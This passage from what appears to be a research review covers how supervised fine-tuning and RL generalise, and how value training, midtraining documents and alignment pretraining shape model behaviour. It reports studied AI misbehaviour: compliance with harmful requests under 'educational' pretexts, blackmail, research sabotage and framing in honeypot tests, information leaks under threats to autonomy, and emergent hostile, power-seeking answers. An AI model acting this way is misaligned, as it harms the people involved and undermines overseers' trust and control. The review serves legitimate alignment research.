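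The type of training data mattered at least as much. These are Qwen3-14B-Base's scores after eight epochs on different datasets:

| Training data | AIME (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, full reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
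| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Arithmetic game, full reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on human-written solutions to the same questions made the model worse at every task in the table. The 20,000 examples in the last row come from Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. They contain no science, so the nine-point gain on graduate-level science questions must come from making better use of what the model already knew. Ren and colleagues credit habits such as trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. When they trained InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with weaker reasoning, on the same examples, its AIME score rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

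Larger models also gained more within the Qwen3 family. After training on the full mathematics data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the 8- and 4-billion versions improved less, and the 1.7-billion version improved little or got worse, even at mathematics. The smallest model kept writing long answers without the expected improvement.

Training on the full reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after generating justifications such as "for educational purposes". Training on the final solutions alone increased compliance much less.

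Longer training doesn't always help with unfamiliar tasks. When Lin and colleagues trained on bare answers with a fixed prompt, scores under changed instructions rose briefly, then collapsed with further training. A model needs many passes over the data to learn long solutions properly, but only a few to learn short answers to an unchanging prompt, and further passes then mainly strengthen the shortcut.

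### Giving SFT as much data as RL

RL usually sees far more text than the SFT it competes with. For each question, it may generate eight answers and learn from both the good and the bad ones, while an SFT dataset typically contains one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, evened this out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics questions and averaged its scores on twelve tests outside mathematics:

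| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 |
| SFT, one correct answer per question, from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 |
| SFT, one correct answer per question, from the RL-trained model | 38.7 |
| SFT, one per question, 70% from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B | 40.1 |
| SFT, as many answers as RL, all from the RL-trained model | 43.7 |
| SFT, as many answers as RL, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | 44.4 |

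SFT scored slightly below RL when it matched only RL's number of correct answers, 39,623. It caught up when Hou and colleagues also added 98,641 wrong answers, many of which they suggest contain sound intermediate steps. The best SFT version finished 0.6 points ahead, but that is about the size of the measurement error, so it equalled RL and may not have beaten it. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture and RL again scored about the same, at 42.6 and 42.5.

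The source of the answers mattered even with the larger dataset. When Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, wrote all of them, the average was only 36.7. Answers from the RL-trained model worked better, probably because they were closer to what the student would write itself. The result is less useful in practice because a developer has to run RL first to get those answers.

Formatting may explain much of the original gap. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per question, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro. Questions in that benchmark have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A score this far below chance suggests that the scoring software couldn't extract an answer from most responses. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the difference between this model and the RL model.

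Another explanation, from Hou and colleagues, is that larger datasets include more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. They used a model to label 138 methods, from parity arguments to generating functions. When they removed solutions with the rarest methods from the training data, the tuned model's uses of such methods in correct MMLU-Pro answers fell from 108 to 40. They also prove that a one-layer network trained with SFT does well on new problems if the required methods were common enough in training, and badly if those methods were very rare. With RL, the same network learns all the correct methods equally because each earns the same reward.

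RL also filters its data during training. The common algorithm GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question. If the answers are all right or all wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that question. RL therefore learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in models that read images to this filtering, and reduces the gap by filtering the SFT data. Similarly, Hou and colleagues found that SFT transferred better after they dropped the questions that RL had never solved, even though this cut the training set from 15,000 examples to about 10,000.

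Hou and colleagues' results conflict with those of Ren and colleagues on repetition. With the number of updates fixed, Ren and colleagues' model scored 59.9% on the science questions after eight passes over 2,500 examples, and 46.8% after one pass over 20,000. Hou and colleagues also held computation fixed, but their models did worse whenever repeated answers replaced distinct ones. The experiments used different models, teachers and learning rates, and neither isolates the cause of the conflict. New examples also worked better than repeated ones on O'Neill and colleagues' business tasks, so a developer can't assume that repetition is better outside long reasoning.

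### The SFT loss as a reward

Another explanation blames the SFT objective itself. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the standard RL update, which follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here the model draws a response y to the input x, r is its reward, and the gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes y more probable. SFT draws nothing from the model, but its update for a reference response y* can take the same form:

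$$\nabla\log p_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 when the response matches the reference y* exactly and 0 otherwise. The two sides are equal because the model would produce y* with probability p(y*|x), which cancels the division. SFT can therefore be read as RL with a strange reward, which is 1/p(y*|x) for the reference and 0 for any other response, however good. The reward is larger when the model was less likely to write the reference.

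Wu and colleagues' method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which cancels the division:

$$L_{\text{DFT}}=-\sum_t \text{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The function sg makes the optimiser treat p_t as a fixed number, so p_t changes the size of the update but is not itself optimised. The upward push on the correct token's score is 1 − p in ordinary SFT and p(1 − p) in DFT.

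| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Implicit reward in SFT, 1/p | 100 | 1.1 |
| Push from SFT | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Push from DFT | 0.0099 | 0.09 |

SFT pushes the rare token about ten times as hard as the common one, while DFT pushes it about a ninth as hard as the common one. Wu and colleagues warn that the large implicit reward makes SFT's updates unstable. This risk is easy to overstate, because a reward of 100 applies to a token the model would write only once in a hundred times, and the push on the token's score can never exceed 1. Still, most of SFT's push goes to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and some of those appear only because of how one author happened to phrase the text.

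DFT beat SFT on five mathematics benchmarks for all five models after training on 100,000 mathematics examples. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 21.3% before training, 23.6% after SFT and 37.2% after DFT. The corresponding averages for Llama-3.1-8B were 1.0%, 6.3% and 11.0%. DFT also did better on most programming tests. The mathematics benchmarks contain harder problems in the subject the models trained on, so these results don't show how DFT performs on new subjects or under changed rules. Ren and colleagues point out that the training solutions vary in quality, and some of DFT's lead may come from learning less from badly written ones.

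For the same reason, DFT is poor at teaching a model anything new, because it barely raises the probability of tokens that had a low probability before training. On questions about facts, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. If a base model gave the end token a probability of 0.05 after a complete answer, DFT's update towards stopping would be one twentieth of the usual size. The ordinary loss is therefore safer for a first round of SFT on a base model, or for teaching a behaviour the model rarely shows.

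Lin and colleagues largely removed the failures under changed rules by using better data with the ordinary loss, so the training objective can't fully explain those failures.

### How far the results reach

The best-supported result is that SFT on answers alone with a fixed prompt teaches a model to ignore the parts of the prompt that never vary. Two research groups found this in Llama and Qwen models. Only Lin and colleagues tested varying the prompt as a remedy, but it had a large effect in both models and both games they used.

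Researchers also broadly agree that training on checked, worked solutions transfers better than training on answers alone. Even in Zhao and colleagues' multiplication tests, where RL outperformed SFT, worked solutions raised SFT's accuracy on three-digit by five-digit problems from 6% to 94%. Chu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both needed some SFT before RL could work, because their starting models rarely produced anything that earned a reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with RL without any SFT first, so the need for SFT depends on the base model.

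Other findings have narrower support. Hou and colleagues' matching experiments used only Qwen models and trained them only on mathematics, and their error estimates don't cover variation between training runs. Ren and colleagues checked the most widely. They also found the dip and recovery when training on code and in InternLM and Granite models, and less clearly in Gemma, but the Countdown result is convincing only for Qwen3.

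Nearly all the training in these comparisons used tasks whose answers a program can check. Deciding whether to ask before deleting a file is not such a task, and no experiment comparable to the arithmetic game shows that good judgement in one setting improves it in another. The lesson about fixed prompts should still apply, so the permissions stated in the training prompts need to vary. The developer can keep a few kinds of permission out of the training data and test the model on those before and after tuning.

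## Training for character and values: what carries over to new situations

A trait such as honesty about uncertainty only becomes apparent across many different situations. Suppose a developer tunes a base model on 3,000 dialogues in which an assistant admits that it doesn't know something. In one, a user asks when a village church was built, and the assistant says it isn't sure and suggests the parish records. The developer wants the model to admit uncertainty when it has good reason to. But the dialogues fit two other rules equally well, hedging every answer and writing in the style of this dataset. All three rules produce the same responses to the training questions, so a low loss doesn't show which one the model has learned.

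New situations can separate them:

| Test | Admit real uncertainty | Hedge every answer | Copy the dataset's style |
|---|---|---|---|
| New format: "What is 1+1?" | Answers 2 | Answers that it is probably 2 | Answers in the usual phrases, perhaps with a source to consult |
| Agent task: a script needs a file path the model hasn't seen | Looks for the file or asks | Asks about every step | May guess, because a script looks nothing like the dialogues |
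| Long conversation: the user keeps insisting that a correct answer is wrong | Keeps the answer and explains it | Backs down | Hard to predict |

The first test found a problem in a real model, Gemini 3 Flash. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The team's explanation matches the risk in the file-deletion example, that a model can learn to show a behaviour everywhere if every training situation calls for it.

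### Positive traits in Gemini 3 Flash

The team then trained Gemini on a broader list of positive traits, using two kinds of generated data. The first was chats, in each of which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a single request for difficult advice with the relevant traits in its system prompt. The team removed this prompt before training. The second was documents, such as Reddit threads, emails and research papers, set in a world where Gemini has these traits. Training on such documents is called synthetic document training, and it usually comes before any chat training.

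None of the four main tests looked like the training chats:

| Test | Situation |
|---|---|
| Delusion validation | The model plays a therapist, and another model plays a client whose delusions escalate over many turns |
| ODCV | An agent with tools is under pressure to meet a target and could break a constraint to do so |
| Agentic misalignment | An agent with access to email faces a conflict of goals or a threat to its autonomy, and could leak information |
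| Audit agents | Another model spends five turns trying to make Gemini violate a particular trait, changing its approach as it goes |

The chats improved results on all four tests, with gains the team describes as mild to significant. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the gains from the chats, and general abilities stayed roughly the same. The team first used a version of Gemini that had already gone through SFT, but document training tended to damage its chat skills, so they later trained mostly from pretrained checkpoints. They spent weeks on documents without a positive result.

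Two of their observations affect how to interpret tests like these. Early models trained on documents could list the right principles when asked, but didn't reliably follow them in conversation. Also, a model that has lost the ability to use tools can look well behaved in an agent test, because it may make up an excuse for not acting.

The team also checked whether better behaviour depended on the style of the chats. Many training answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and many others by directly agreeing or disagreeing. Removing the validating examples and retraining reduced the share of the model's answers that opened that way from 26% to 20%. Doing the same for the examples that opened with agreement or disagreement reduced that share from 52% to 41%. In both cases, scores on the delusion test hardly changed and stayed much better than without the synthetic chats, so at least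 on this test, the model had learned more than how to open an answer.

### Giving reasons as well as actions

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether showing a model the reasons for good behaviour helps. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, already a trained assistant, and measured how often it misbehaved in three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt an agent to reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

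| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, which the assistant declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, declined with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The result in the second row is surprisingly poor, given that every example showed the right action in a scenario much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues got the reasoning in the third row by adding instructions to the system prompt when generating the responses. The most effective instructions also told the model to value transparency and leave final decisions to people, so the two sets of responses may have differed in the values they expressed as well as in how fully they explained them.

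The last row is the best evidence of transfer, because in the advice data the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, without tools. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in less familiar situations more often than later models. The quality of the advice also mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

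Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) put the reasons in documents instead. Their method, model spec midtraining, first trains a model on documents that connect its intended behaviour to underlying values, then fine-tunes it on chats that demonstrate the behaviour. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, remeasured the models that Li's team had released. Both had started as trained assistants, and the test was again one of agentic misalignment:

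| Model and measurement | Before training | Chats alone | Documents, then chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, original | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, remeasured | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, remeasured | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The documents made a very large difference to the older model, but Baines and colleagues measured a difference of only about three points in the newer one.

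In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained one model on documents that connected a liking for cream cheese with affordability, and another on documents that connected it with America. They then trained both models on the same chats in favour of cream cheese. The first model learned a broader preference for affordable things, while the second learned more favourable views of America.

Documents about America could make a model more pro-American without any help from the chats, however. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues calculated

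$$\Delta = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{chats}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

where T is the strength of the broader attitude after each kind of training. Suppose documents alone raise it by 10 points and chats alone by 5. If both together raise it by 15, Δ is zero and the documents haven't changed the effect of the chats. If both together raise it by 25, Δ is 10. Baines and colleagues tried this on six models with both explanations. Of the twelve values, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were too close to zero to count. They had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and ran each condition once, so the reproduction is approximate. It does suggest that giving a reason can change how a behaviour generalises, but not in every model.

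### When a few examples point the other way

Baines and colleagues also built a test in which, as in the uncertainty dialogues, two different motives could explain the same examples. In a fictional world, an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that allocates work using rules about skill, rest and previous jobs.

They started from base models, trained them on documents about dispatchers with one motive or the other, and gave them ordinary instruction tuning. SFT on 8,192 dispatch examples followed, in which the cheapest crew was always the one the charter would choose. Then they tested the models on cases where the two motives disagreed. These are the results for GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model:

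| Motive in the documents | Choices that fit the motive after ambiguous examples | After replacing 2% with contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Minimise cost | 92% | 46% |

Documents can therefore determine which motive a model learns when the examples are ambiguous. But 164 contrary examples undid most of the effect of 190 million tokens of document training. This is plausible because, once 2% of the examples favour the cheaper crew over the charter's choice, minimising cost fits the whole dataset while following the charter fits only 98% of it. Real datasets are more likely to contain mistakes in both directions. When 10% of examples favoured each motive and the rest were ambiguous, the documents still had less influence than when all the examples were ambiguous.

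When asked in chat, the charter-trained model that had switched to the cheapest crew still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Asking a model about its values is evidently a weak test of whether it acts on them.

The documents also only partly taught the rules that the SFT examples never demonstrated. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 53% of cases after training on documents about them, compared with 19% after training on unrelated text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone apply them. In a second setting, a fictional version of Python, use of the rules missing from the examples declined during fine-tuning. Someone writing dialogues about uncertainty should therefore include each important kind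 of case, even if documents have already explained the principle.

### Documents about AI during pretraining

If documents can influence a model before SFT, ordinary web text about AI may do so too. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens in *Alignment Pretraining*. One version had nearly all text about AI filtered out. Two others had the unfiltered text plus about 1% of generated documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one version and badly for the other.

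The models answered 4,174 questions, each asking them to choose between one aligned and one misaligned action. The generated documents used scenarios like those in the "article" questions, but not those in the "textbook" questions.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
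| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so on average the ordinary model favoured the aligned action only weakly, and training on the good examples made that preference strong. The textbook result shows transfer to new scenarios, though the questions had the same two-choice format and were written by the same model. The difference persisted after SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. It also scored about four percentage points lower on average on general benchmarks.

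When a first version of the study appeared in December 2025, readers disputed whether the order of the training data or its content explained the result. If order explains it, the documents work because the model is trained on them early, before any assistant training. One critic thought content was more likely and suspected that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The critic proposed training an ordinary pretrained model on the documents, then giving it the same post-training.

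The revised study comes close to that experiment. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of the documents in the last 1% of base-model training, and after post-training the model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time. The model that saw such documents throughout base-model training, with eleven times as many tokens of them, did so 13.2% of the time. Early exposure was therefore not essential, which favours the critic's view on timing. But both models saw the documents before post-training, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of adding them afterwards.

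OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, supports the suspicion about similarity. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini and trained copies of it on 340 million tokens of the good or bad documents. All copies, including one that had seen neither, then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety training. On the two-choice questions, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic chats, the copies trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as the copy that had seen neither, and on one benchmark the bad documents worked better than the good ones. On agent tasks, the copies showed no clear difference on average. One possible explanation is that any discussion of AI misconduct makes the subject more prominent to the model, which makes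 good behaviour easier to learn in later training.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AI systems. Training a base model on these texts and then on general chats cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment on a smaller Claude model, the advantage of the documents about principles lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. OpenAI's reinforcement learning was for mathematics, coding and other reasoning, and the documents also differed, so it isn't clear which difference explains the better result.

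### Compassion, before and after more fine-tuning

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared documents and dialogues as ways to teach one value. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a trained assistant, on roughly 2,700 examples of one kind or the other. The documents were reports in which concern for animal welfare led to good outcomes, and the dialogues showed an assistant giving compassionate answers. Both copies then trained on ordinary instruction data that had nothing to do with animals. A judge model scored their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare:

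| Unrelated examples after the compassion training | Trained on documents | Trained on dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but most of it was gone after training on 2,500 unrelated examples and nearly all of it after 5,000. The two models also received different amounts of training, because the documents were much longer and all their tokens counted towards the loss. The model trained on them received about 5.1 million tokens on compassion, compared with 0.19 million for the other.

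A second experiment is better evidence that the content mattered. A model trained on animal welfare documents scored 55.7%, while one trained on documents about urban density, produced in the same way, scored 44.8%. The first model's responses also showed more compassion towards people, although there was no mention of people in its documents, and this lasted through later fine-tuning. One reason for caution is that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and served as the judge. Scores were eight or nine points lower with documents written by Grok and Claude models, and part of that difference could be due to the judge's bias towards its own style.

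Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their effect faded, while that of Tice and colleagues lasted, because their own training started from an existing assistant instead of a base model. That can't be the whole explanation, since ordinary SFT also greatly reduced compassion when they started from the base version of Llama. The amount of data may matter more, as Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million tokens of documents, about a hundred times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh.

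### Unwanted transfer from narrow examples

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning can also spread bad behaviour far beyond the examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was already a trained assistant, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The examples never mentioned evil intentions, but the model sometimes gave hostile or power-seeking answers to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, by two of the same researchers, reports a rate of 20% for GPT-4o on eight questions chosen in advance. They warn that the rate varies between training runs with identical settings, and that small changes to the questions can have large effects.

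Tennant, Timm and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, repeated the experiment with one training run and got about 6%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct barely changed after training on the insecure code, but became much more misaligned after training on 2,752 examples of dangerous medical advice. The advice was often absurd. One answer to a question about a heart condition recommended daily alcohol for depression. The tuned model also claimed that Mickey Mouse wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, so it may partly have learned to give ridiculous answers, since the medical examples are as consistent with that as with learning to be malicious.

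Later estimates disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both above 200 billion parameters, and severity rose with model size. Most models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the problem while keeping over 90% of task performance. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment in 27% of answers after training on medical data, 35% after finance and 27% after sports, when models were tested on 168 prompts outside those subjects. The type of data may explain much of the disagreement, given how differently Llama responded to code and to medical advice.

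Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of misalignment also depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, and that a test can count lost ability as bad intentions. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, across eight models and 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so two models with a rate of 27% may not have changed in the same way.

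### Explanations, and the trouble with testing a base model

The most common explanation for why training on harmful answers affects behaviour on other subjects is that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and assistant training makes a friendly one the default. Harmful examples then make a malicious character more likely, and that character behaves badly on every subject. Another explanation is that assistant training changes behaviour only superficially, so a little harmful data can reverse it. A third is that pretraining data contains so much text about dangerous AI that models learn to predict that an AI will behave that way.

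Tuning a base model would help choose between these explanations. If the effect comes from reversing a layer of assistant training, it shouldn't appear in a model without that training. But *Open problems in emergent misalignment* points out that a base model tuned on 6,000 pieces of Python may answer everything with code, leaving little to judge. Even if it answers some general questions, as Hewitt and colleagues' Python-trained model did, a judge could mistake a muddled answer for a misaligned one. Adding ordinary chats to the data would make the answers easier to judge, but it would also supply the assistant training the experiment is meant to leave out.

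Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded the internal activity of pretrained and instruction-tuned models as they read the test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. The activity of either kind of model could be used to predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be after that fine-tuning. Pretraining therefore seems to influence where the misalignment appears, which fits the explanation based on characters, but this doesn't show that a base model would become misaligned.

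The evidence for the third explanation is mixed. Tennant and colleagues restored misaligned models to their original level of alignment by training them on optimistic questions and answers about AI. The new text may have changed the models' predictions of how AI behaves, or further training on harmless data may have weakened the effects of the earlier training. Tice and colleagues took a more direct approach by adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining, but this did not protect their models from emergent misalignment.

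If harmful examples can bring out a generally bad character, good examples in one subject should improve behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues found this with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5% of a model's training data with health conversations in which they rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better on 17 tests outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding tasks, than a model given the same amount of ordinary training. The nearest result in SFT is from Kutasov and colleagues, whose model improved on agent tasks after training on 3 million tokens of advice, but that model was already a trained assistant.

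## Side effects: invented facts, lost skills, uniform output and inherited traits

Fine-tuning on accurate, polite answers can still make a model more likely to invent facts, weaken skills it already had, and make its answers more alike. If a closely related model wrote the data, the fine-tuned model may also pick up that model's preferences, even when no example mentions them.

### Invented facts

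Synthetic answers often come from a teacher model that has learned more facts than the student. Suppose a training example pairs a question about where Benedict is with the answer "Hubbard County", while the base model's guesses are Louisiana and New Mexico. Training on that answer rewards the model for naming a place it had no basis for choosing. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and others have suggested that this teaches a model to respond confidently whether or not it has learned the answer.

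The example comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), who tested the idea on Google's base model PaLM 2-S. They sampled 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. A fact was "well known" if the model always got it right with greedy decoding, and "partly known" if it sometimes did. They then tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of facts and tested them on other questions.

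| Facts in the training data | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, after 50 epochs | Well-known facts, best epoch | Well-known facts, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Partly known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model gave wrong answers for nearly half of the facts it had known well. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so stopping after 5 to 10 epochs avoided most of the damage. Training on partly known facts gave the best overall result, which is a reason not to train only on the facts the model is surest of.

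In datasets that mixed known and unknown facts, a simple formula predicted accuracy well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the dataset made up of known examples that the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown examples. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.1% when the model has learned all the known examples and a tenth of the unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on kinds of question missing from the training data, though by less.

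Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the unknown answers in the training data with "I don't know". When half the dataset was unknown, the model tuned this way answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model tuned on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, but right answers fell from 43% to 36%.

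### Learned guessing or overwritten facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B but doubt that learned guessing explains it. They taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names spliced from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After 10,000 facts, accuracy on real places fell by 10.3 points with the spliced names and 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it fell by 39 points with the spliced names and at most 4 with the codes. If the model were only learning to guess, accuracy should fall by about the same amount in both cases.

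Their explanation is that the model stores similar names in similar ways, so an update for one spills over to the others. In a simplified model of memory, learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of country y as an answer for Milan by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, k is the model's internal representation of a place, u is the output direction for a country and ū is the average direction the model currently predicts. The last factor measures how similar the two places look to the model. It is large for Bergadena and small for a code.

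There is still good evidence that fine-tuning teaches models to guess. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a set of human-written conversations into single claims and checked which ones Qwen3-4B-Base could recall. They then varied the share of known claims in the training answers, keeping the prompts and 302 refusals the same, and asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people.

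| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims that were true | True claims in total | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Since the training data for all three versions contained the same number of refusals, the jump from 13 to 214 suggests that the model learned when to refuse, which overwritten facts can't easily explain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a similar finding, that tuned models' answers to unfamiliar questions follow the pattern of the answers to unfamiliar questions in their training data.

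The two explanations are compatible because the experiments measure different errors. Kaplan and colleagues count only facts that the model knew before tuning, while the biography test probably included many people the model knew little about even then.

The remedies differ accordingly. For overwritten facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They froze a copy of the model after one epoch on known facts, then continued training with a penalty for departing from the copy's probabilities. The loss of known facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones. If the new facts aren't needed, training only the attention layers works too, as the model then learned just 1% of them. Both remedies also worked on 15,000 of Alpaca's examples:

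| Training on Alpaca | Accuracy on known facts | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The remedy for learned guessing is to change the training data. Becker and colleagues had a stronger model remove claims the base model could not recall, or write a refusal when too little remained. The share of true claims in biographies rose from 36.0% with ordinary SFT to 56.2%. By their counts, false claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but true claims also fell by half, and the model refused to describe 252 of the 500 people. Training on the base model's own answers did not help, because those answers also contained errors.

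### Lost skills and distance from the starting model

As well as damaging factual accuracy, fine-tuning can make a model lose skills it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. As the models improved at the new task, those trained with RL kept nearly all their old skills, while those trained with SFT lost skills, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

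The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from those of the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over prompts x from the new task, where π₀ gives the starting model's probability for a response y and π the tuned model's. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and large if the tuned model has nearly abandoned responses that the starting model often gave.

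Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, with these probabilities:

| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answer | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Tuned on its own correct answers | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Tuned on a teacher that always writes B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.33 |

Both tuned models are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved about 16 times as far from its starting point. RL tends towards the smaller change because it reinforces answers the model already gives, whereas SFT trains the model to match the data, however much that differs from its existing answers.

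KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. In the small network, the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which correct labels would change that network's outputs least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so the distance between the training data and the model's existing outputs seems to matter more than the SFT loss. They don't yet know why shifting a model's outputs on one task harms its performance on others.

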